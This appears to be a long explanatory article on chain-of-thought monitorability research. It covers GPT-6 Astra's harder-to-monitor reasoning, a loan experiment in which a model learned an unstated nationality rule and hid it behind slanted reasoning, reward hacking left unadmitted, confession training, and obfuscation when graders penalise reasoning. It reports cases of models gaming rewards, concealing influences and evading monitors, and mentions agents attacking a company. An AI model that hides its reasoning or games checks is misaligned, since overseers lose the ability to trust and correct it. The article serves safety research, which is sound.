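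This protection weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing any reasoning (their no-CoT capability). The formula from Wen's team shows why. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem write out the steps, and those attempts are right 95% of the time. If the other attempts are right only 30% of the time, the attempts with steps get an average GRPO score of +0.67. If a more capable model is right 90% of the time without the steps, that average falls to +0.09, and the reward does little to keep the steps in the text. The same could happen within one training run as the model learns to answer directly, which is another possible cause of the plateau.

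### What models can do without writing

One way to measure a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning (its no-CoT capability) is a time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this on competition mathematics for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

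AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. These estimates are rough, and according to the analysis, reliable ones will need longer tasks. But even 8 minutes would be more than twice AISI's figure for Sol.

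OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect such changes. It uses two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability, or how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, or how well it controls the properties of its own chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

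A base model is a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a perplexity of about 1.6.

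Learning to predict text better probably also helps a model reason without a chain of thought, because people often write down results without the working. To predict what follows "37 × 24 =", a model has to produce 888 without writing out partial products. Pretraining rewards every improvement of this kind, so models gain some of this ability before reinforcement learning begins.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with no-CoT capability after fine-tuning, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The correlation can't show that perplexity itself is the cause, since newer base models also tend to be larger and to have different training data. That matters less to an overseer than it might seem, because developers lower perplexity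 by making just these changes.

### Do larger models depend less on their steps?

Lanham's team found that a larger model relied less on its written reasoning for most ordinary questions. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) seems to conflict with that result. It found that larger models relied more on their written steps, but it used an artificial task in which every correct intermediate step is known.

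In this task, the model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes start as ABCD and the model must swap boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3. The correct arrangements are BACD and then BCAD. Xin replaces an intermediate arrangement with a wrong one, for example CABD instead of BACD, and lets the model continue. The model has followed the altered step if it ends with CBAD, and has ignored the change and recovered the right answer if it ends with BCAD.

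Xin ran 25 open-weight models on 1,800 of these problems, with up to 24 swaps each. The table shows results for the Qwen3 models that had post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The last two columns show accuracy when the model had to answer without writing any steps. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time.

| Parameters | Answer follows the altered step | Right without steps, two swaps | Right without steps, four or more swaps |
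|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 billion | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Some of the rise in the second column comes from competence, since a model that can't track swaps can't carry a planted error forward correctly either. To allow for this, Xin also counted only the problems where the model's own steps were correct before the change. Among the models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80).

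Post-training made almost no difference in models with 4 billion parameters or more. This comparison doesn't separate RLVR from the rest of post-training, and Xin ran the post-trained models with their long reasoning mode switched off, so it is only weak evidence about RLVR.

These results don't really conflict with those from Lanham's team or OpenAI. On an easy science question, a large model often has the answer before it writes anything, so cutting the text changes little. With four or more swaps, none of Xin's models could get the answer without writing, so they had to use what they had written. In the two-swap column, accuracy rises from 9% to 58% as the models grow, which is the change that worries OpenAI. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might manage four swaps or ten without writing.

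Xin also cites a study in which larger models lost less accuracy when researchers planted errors in mathematical reasoning. A model can sometimes spot a mathematical mistake by checking it against the question, but to spot a wrong arrangement of boxes, it would have to redo all the swaps up to that point.

Following the steps is also a different matter from disclosing an influence, as Xin points out.

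### Why did OpenAI's findings on control change?

A model that can control its reasoning text may also be able to keep things out of it, so this controllability matters to an overseer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that models have very little of it. The researchers added a simple instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters, to questions from established benchmarks and measured the share of chains of thought that complied.

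Across more than 13,000 of these tasks, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

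By November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their reasoning. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the model and the tasks it is trained on. The OLMo run trained a small model on mathematics, where following an instruction about the wording of its reasoning would earn no reward. Such training also tends to make reasoning longer, which makes it harder for models to control.

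The newest models train in more varied settings. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages. Some of what a model learns about controlling its messages could plausibly carry over to its reasoning, though Pachocki gives no evidence that this has happened.

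The best lead is a statement by Tomek Korbak, who worked on both OpenAI studies, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September 2026. He said that control had increased over the course of reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and that it correlated strongly with capability without a chain of thought across a few generations of models. That makes sense, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can change the text to suit an instruction and still get the answer right. But a few generations of models from one company provide few data points, and several other things changed between them.

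Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the increase. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card figures for chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of these, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

General capability can't be the whole explanation either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's. How each company trains its models presumably matters too. In March, OpenAI had said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

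### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. This technique lets a model run the same text through its layers more than once, instead of the usual once, so it does more computation before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) explained that this can make models much cheaper to run, but part of the reasoning never appears in natural language.

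Safety researchers reacted before OpenAI had published any details. In *Red Alert* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that OpenAI was about to cross a red line and that such techniques might make monitoring "difficult or impossible". Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought that Astra probably made limited use of the technique, and worried more that developers would keep adding hidden computation until models hardly needed text. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

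Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astra therefore could not perform a much longer series of dependent steps between tokens than a 2023 model could. This persuaded some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now called the architecture less bad than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw "something of a race to the bottom" on monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

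Neither side disputes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, adds that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though generally still understandable. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

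Sources disagree about what caused the drop. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, and said that OpenAI did not think direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the architecture were responsible. Pachocki also writes that better pretraining has made models much smarter without verbalised reasoning, and that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to capability, but not all of it. By its estimate, Astra's general ability should have given it a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, well short of 30. It suggests that recurrent depth or some undisclosed change in training made up the difference. It presents this as the more hopeful explanation, because a company can reverse a design choice more easily than it can stop making models smarter.

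OpenAI's November findings are consistent with both views, since they link no-CoT reasoning to lower perplexity and to some changes in architecture. Separating the two effects in Astra would require training otherwise identical models with and without the extra passes. Outsiders can't do that, and according to the LessWrong post they can't test Astra with its reasoning switched off either, because OpenAI doesn't offer that setting to the public. AISI's test may also have been contaminated, and if Astra's real horizon is nearer 8 minutes than 30, there is little left to explain.

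The two sides also disagree about how much safety comes from models needing to write down their reasoning. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. The LessWrong post objects that a task can require a model to write some of its reasoning without requiring it to write anything incriminating. Someone plotting a revolution can keep a notebook of train times, knowing that the secret police will read it, and never write down what the trains are for. This seems right, and it means that a model's no-CoT time horizon understates what it could do without revealing its intentions. The size of the gap depends on how much of its planning the model can leave unwritten, which scores on mathematics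 problems don't measure.

OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But according to the post, some of OpenAI's evidence comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, so that evidence is weaker if the chain of thought reveals less.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. OpenAI says it is trying to find out whether it can reverse the rise in control in future training runs. It is also working on monitors that read a model's internal activations, and on training that encourages monitorability without giving models a reason to hide what they are doing.

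## Can models be trained to say outright what influenced them?

As models need their written steps less, training them only to give good answers is less likely to lead them to disclose what influenced them. Developers could train models directly to state these influences. They may have to, because a model can learn a habit from its rewards without ever writing it down.

### A habit missing from the reasoning

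In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, a new habit, then looked for that habit in its chain of thought. The model read about invented loan applicants, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* draws on these experiments, whose write-up the researchers call preliminary.

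In the main run, the reward counted approval as correct for every Canadian and rejection as correct for every American. The model's instructions were only to judge whether the applicant would repay. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and proper formatting and a valid answer earned up to 0.5 each. The content of the model's reasoning did not affect the reward.

The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the applicant's details.

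The model described the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. Two applications described a 65-year-old male administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, and differed only in his nationality. When he was Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and approved the loan, but when he was American, it called the risk of default relatively high and rejected him. Either explanation looks reasonable alone, so an overseer would have to compare them to notice anything wrong.

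The team then took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model give a new recommendation after the same reasoning. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so most of nationality's effect came through the slanted reasoning. When the model could add to the reasoning before giving its recommendation, 75% stayed the same. When it kept only the first half of the reasoning and rewrote the rest, about 37% stayed the same.

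Readers of the post questioned how much this shows. One argued that the model decides from the nationality at the start and uses its reasoning as a convenient record of the decision, and that longer training might teach it to ignore this record. Another pointed out that the reasoning often ends by stating the conclusion, so keeping it almost guarantees the same recommendation. Both objections are fair, but they concern how the model uses the text, and the text is no more honest if they are right.

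The team also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income, and the model learned all but one. As the formula from Wen's team predicts, the model cited the deciding attribute as a reason more often after training if citing it had been associated with correct answers before training, and less often if not. The changes were small, though, and for most rules the model still gave the real reason fairly rarely.

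Even those rates are probably too high. One rule approved only applicants with negative net income, and the judge model gave credit for any reasoning that relied on net income. But the model being judged described a $90 surplus as too small to support more debt and a $940 deficit as insignificant, which hides the rule.

These results come from one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. Other models differ widely in how often they acknowledge what they are doing. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined the reasoning behind confirmed cases of cheating on coding tasks. Two Qwen coding models acknowledged the cheating in about 70% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 0.4%, and Gemma-3-12B in none.

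### Teaching the admission first

Arditi's team noted that training can hardly reinforce an explanation the model never writes. If so, developers could teach the model to write such explanations before reinforcement learning starts. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. Siegel and Turpin compare it to a student who learns that a professor has strong and sometimes wrong opinions, and writes essays that agree with them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts fabricated reasoning among the most harmful forms of reward hacking.

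The method, verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT), comes before the reinforcement learning that tempts the model to cheat:

1. Give Llama 3.1 8B questions from MMLU, with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer.
2. Find cases where the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't admit it.
3. Have Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model wrote without the cue, so that it now reaches the cued answer and gives the cue as the reason.
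4. Fine-tune the model on these edited texts, along with ordinary reasoning for questions where the cue made no difference.
5. Run GRPO with a flawed reward that pays for the cued wrong answer when there is a cue, and for the right answer when there isn't.

The fine-tuning used only two cues, a black square beside an option and an answer inserted as if the model had given it. The reinforcement learning added five more, including a professor's opinion, leaked metadata and grading code.

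Turpin's team compared VFT with two alternatives. One model went straight to reinforcement learning. Another first had bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which teaches a model to reason as if the cue weren't there. The main measure was the share of all responses that followed the cue without admitting it:

undetected hacks = share of answers the cue influenced × (1 − share of those that admit it)

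These are the results for the five cues that the fine-tuning left out:

| Training before RL | Admission before RL | Admission after RL | Undetected hacks before RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Resisting cues (BCT) | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Admitting cues (VFT) | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. The BCT model had looked best beforehand because it rarely followed a cue, but training on the flawed reward removed that resistance, and the model almost never admitted that the cues influenced it. A developer who tested the models only before reinforcement learning would have wrongly chosen the BCT model.

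Without VFT, the model admitted about a tenth of its hacks both before and after reinforcement learning, as we would expect if the reward reinforced admitted and hidden hacks equally. With VFT, the rate more than doubled over the same training, probably because attempts that discussed the cue were more likely to end with the cued answer and earn the reward. Turpin's team likewise suggest that VFT made it easier for the model to learn the hack by reasoning about it openly.

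The 94% is less impressive because the model also claimed many influences that weren't real. Before reinforcement learning, the VFT model correctly made no such claim in 97% of cases where a new cue hadn't affected its answer. Late in training, it claimed to be influenced almost every time, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, fell from a peak of 77% to 57%. If it was reporting 94% of real influences at that point, it was also claiming an influence in about 80% of the cases where there was none.

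Turpin's team point out that always admitting influence was the best policy in their artificial setting, where nearly every cue did change the answer. They expect a more realistic mixture of data to avoid the problem, but they didn't test one. The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often included the answer the model would otherwise have given, while later ones were mostly just acknowledgments that there was a hint.

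VFT may also encourage some kinds of cheating. If a hack is too complex to carry out without written reasoning, a model that doesn't mention the hack probably isn't using it. But a model that has learned through VFT to discuss hacks might find some that it would otherwise have missed.

### Does the habit of admitting carry over?

The five new cues were absent from fine-tuning but present in reinforcement learning. In a stricter test, Turpin's team left three cues out of both stages. The models still learned to follow these cues about 70% of the time. The VFT model reported 74% of the influences, and undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model without preparatory fine-tuning and 66% for the BCT model.

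So the admissions carry over to new cues, though these are much like the ones in training. All of them are visible in the prompt and point towards an answer. Other methods have had mixed results on unfamiliar hints. Hase and Potts (2026) found in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that their gains did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, while one method in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* kept the influence of unseen wrong hints visible in the reasoning.

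*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that simpler training transferred more widely. The researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then instructed the models to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task, and questioned them about it under pressure to conceal it. The F1 score for detecting hidden goals, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. Without the training, it was 0 because the model lied. Questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details.

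Admitting a hidden goal goes well beyond admitting a wrong date in a quiz. But the researchers had put the goal in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it could read, whereas the loan model had no such text.

### A separate report with its own reward

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions and policies. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, and in a quarter of cases the model then had to report any violations of OpenAI's safety policy. A judge model scored each report for accuracy, and training rewarded accurate reports whether or not the model had broken the rules.

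Suppose the model passes a coding test by cheating. If one grader scored the answer and the confession together, the model might lose its reward by confessing. With separate rewards, confessing doesn't lower the reward for the answer, and an accurate confession gets a higher reward than a denial.

The researchers tested GPT-5 on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as questions about obscure facts, which can lead a model to make up answers, and impossible problems, which can lead it to cheat. After the training, the model was much more likely to confess. It still missed some violations, and the newsletter attributes all the observed failures to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but an overseer still can't rely on confessions to reveal every violation. For example, a model that miscounts the words in an essay and believes that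 it met the limit won't report a violation.

A convincing denial can also earn as much reward as the truth if the judge can't detect whether the model cheated. If developers penalise whatever the confessions reveal, the model again has an incentive to hide things, so the researchers kept the two kinds of training on separate examples. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk.

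### Why it matters when the model reports

A confession doesn't replace open reasoning, because the model writes it after reaching the answer. Reasoning can be part of how the model reaches the answer, so a hard enough task can force the model to write some of it out, but no task can force it to disclose anything in a confession. A confession also comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file, although a developer can hold back a written answer until the confession arrives.

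Writing the confession afterwards also has advantages. The model can review everything it wrote, a developer can ask about a particular concern, and training can reward honesty without changing how the model reasons. Confessions are most useful for revealing what the chain of thought leaves out, since a monitor can read the rest there.

Without special training, models can be less open with users about what influenced them than they are in their reasoning. The twelve models in Young's study, for instance, acknowledged hints far less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought.

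Giving the model a place to be honest may not help. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that an untrained model wrote in the same pass as its answer, and found that the report mirrored the answer. If a model has just misled the user, an honest report would contradict its answer. Confession training avoids some of this pressure to stay consistent by asking for the report later and rewarding it separately.

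Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the report from the answer more completely in *Split Personality Training*. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to review the model's answers. The adapter is off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer. They then turn it on, and the model writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

To make the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour such as flattery. It then wrote reviews knowing which set the model had received. A reader who saw only the answer wouldn't know this, so the adapter can't do well just by imitating such a reader.

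Dietz's team tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. It might, for example, add a country's population in brackets because it had learned that its reward favoured this. On a set of responses that was half clean, the results were:

| Reviewer | Hacked responses detected | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
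| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with no training examples about reward hacking | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last row is good evidence that honest reporting can carry over to a new kind of misbehaviour. The figures somewhat overstate the result, since the team trained each version once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for the review.

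The adapter versions in the table reread the whole conversation with the extra weights switched on, so their internal states differ slightly from those that produced the answer. When the team kept the original states and switched the adapter on only for the review, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. The cause may be technical, since this setup gave the adapter less freedom to learn what to look for. But the best reviews may also depend more on rereading the answer with knowledge of the model's habits than on retaining information about how the model reached it.

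### Influences the model may not know about

A model can't reliably report an influence unless it represents that influence internally. The reward-hacking model probably represented its biases unusually clearly, because its reviews sometimes named the invented Oxford study that described them. It had apparently learned descriptions of the biases as well as the habits themselves.

The same method detected made-up statistics very poorly unless the training included examples of them. Dietz's team suggest that a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false. A model that flatters a user could have given its honest opinion instead, but a model that invents a percentage may have no record of whether it recalled the number or made it up.

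Readers of the loan study disagreed about the same point. One argued that models don't know what they have learned. Another cited experiments in which models described some of the habits they had picked up from fine-tuning. The first replied that such a model may already have had an internal feature for, say, unsafe code, which fine-tuning only had to switch on, while there is probably no existing feature for a preference for Canadians. The loan experiments don't settle the question, because the model was never asked about its rule.

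Models also confess to things they haven't learned. In *Did you lie?* (2026), ordinary Llama-3.3-70B claimed four traits nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no implanted bad habit that still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that came largely from the question. Developers should therefore check a confession against the model's behaviour and put the same questions to a model known not to have the habit.

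Training models to admit habits that nobody planted is harder still, since developers can't write examples that admit an influence they don't know about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such influences in QwQ-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 107 concepts significantly affected decisions, and the researchers set aside 104 because the model mentioned them in its reasoning. The proportion for QwQ-32B was nearly identical. The few that remained included biases related to race or ethnicity in both models and a bias towards female applicants in QwQ-32B. The researchers suggest that a planted cue is easier to put into words because it is a separate signal in the prompt, while these biases are part of what the model has learned.

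The loan model would be a good test of how much models can be trained to admit. It learned its rule from rewards alone, without anyone describing it in words, and the researchers know exactly what the rule is. They could train the model to confess unrelated faults, then ask both it and a copy that never learned the rule why they had rejected an American applicant. If only the model that learned the rule named nationality, that would be evidence that confession training can get a model to admit a habit it has never read about.

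## What happens when the reasoning text itself is graded?

To get honest reasoning, a developer could have a second model read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning and take away reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat. This is simpler than teaching a model to confess, but the model can regain the reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Suppose a model attempts a coding task four times. Each attempt earns 1 point if it passes the tests, but loses that point if the monitor finds a shortcut in the reasoning.

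| Attempt | Tests | Penalty | Reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Takes a shortcut and says so | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Takes a shortcut without saying so | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Tries to solve the problem and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the penalty, training rewards the silent shortcut as strongly as the real solution, because the grader can't tell them apart. Which one becomes more common depends largely on which the model already produces more often. If the model can rarely solve a problem, that may well be the silent shortcut.

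Researchers call it obfuscation when a model's chain of thought changes to hide behaviour that continues. Yan and Hewitt cite five earlier studies in which training against a monitor caused this.

### Google's accidental penalty

The most informative case outside those experiments is a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the run in October. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of training any production model.

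During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation connects them. If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the 61% overstates how much disclosure fell, probably because a model can use fewer hacking terms and still admit to a shortcut.

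Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the grader, and in that run talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, although it is a single comparison. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model cheat more, since models often find more shortcuts during reinforcement learning anyway. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would have caught many of them. Nobody knows how much further that share would have fallen in a larger run.

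### Accidents in released models

Other developers have made the same kind of mistake while training models they released. OpenAI built an automated system to look for graded reasoning and found it in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of the findings that OpenAI shared with it, and mostly agreed with OpenAI in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. The reviewer says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused.

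The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model revealed a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the penalty would have affected about 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect a penalty this rare. Yet the reviewer argues that there is so much training that even a tiny fraction of it might teach a model to stop making such statements.

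The review estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed statements of this kind. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch the model taking harmful actions, because its reasoning about those actions would be unaffected. The larger loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its text could also omit such statements.

Anthropic exposed reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the problem. At a rate of 8%, a sample of that size almost certainly contains at least one affected episode. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected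 fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. For small leaks, the post suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in finished attempts and checks whether the reward changes.

### When the grader sees only the answer

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct penalty on it, but pressure on the answer can still affect the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this "feedback spillover", a term it credits to Marks and colleagues, and describes two ways it can happen.

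One is through the model's weights. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns in its answers can carry over to its reasoning. For example, if graders reward answers that sound confident, the model may also stop writing down its doubts while it works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that something like this matters more at Anthropic than the accidents do. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into their chains of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering. They sometimes think in the answer, where graders can see it.

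Spillover can also happen because the reasoning comes before the answer and affects it. A model that discusses a shortcut in its reasoning is more likely to mention the shortcut in its answer, where a grader may penalize it. GRPO then applies the low score to the whole attempt, including the reasoning that the grader never saw.

The formula from Wen's team shows that a model can face substantial pressure not to discuss a shortcut in its reasoning, even when the grader reads only answers. Suppose half of the attempts discuss the shortcut, and the grader accepts 60% of the answers that follow such reasoning and 90% of the others. Attempts that discuss the shortcut then get an average score of −0.35, and the others get +0.35. According to the *Roadmap*, penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can stop it from discussing cheating in its reasoning while the cheating continues.

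A developer could apply such a penalty only to the answer's tokens and let the reward for correctness cover the whole attempt. The penalty would then not directly discourage the reasoning before a penalized answer, but habits learned in the answer could still spread to the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Anwar and colleagues already separate the tokens in a similar way for another purpose, with one training objective acting only on the reasoning and another only on the output. In Google's comparison run, talk of hacking held steady despite any remaining spillover, which suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader is still worthwhile.

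### Paying for shorter reasoning

Developers also grade reasoning when they penalise its length, which they do because long chains of thought are slow and expensive. Earlier evidence on the effect of such penalties was mixed. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from a penalty on word count. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that such penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed it on toy tasks. Each team had tested a single penalty, so Lewis-Lim's team compared three ways of shortening the reasoning:

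- ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed length, so a model that hasn't answered by then earns nothing.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts reward for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares attempts at the same question. Before weighting, the shortest right answer gains up to 0.5 and the longest loses up to 0.5, while wrong answers never gain anything for being short.

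They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. This produced 15 trained versions, including those that used L1 at three target lengths.

They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Other models saw its answer to one case, such as a patient's medical record, and predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without its reasoning. The score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

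gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The original models scored between 30% and 38%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38% to about 21%. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, but its score rose slightly, from 30% to 33%, so shorter text isn't necessarily less informative.

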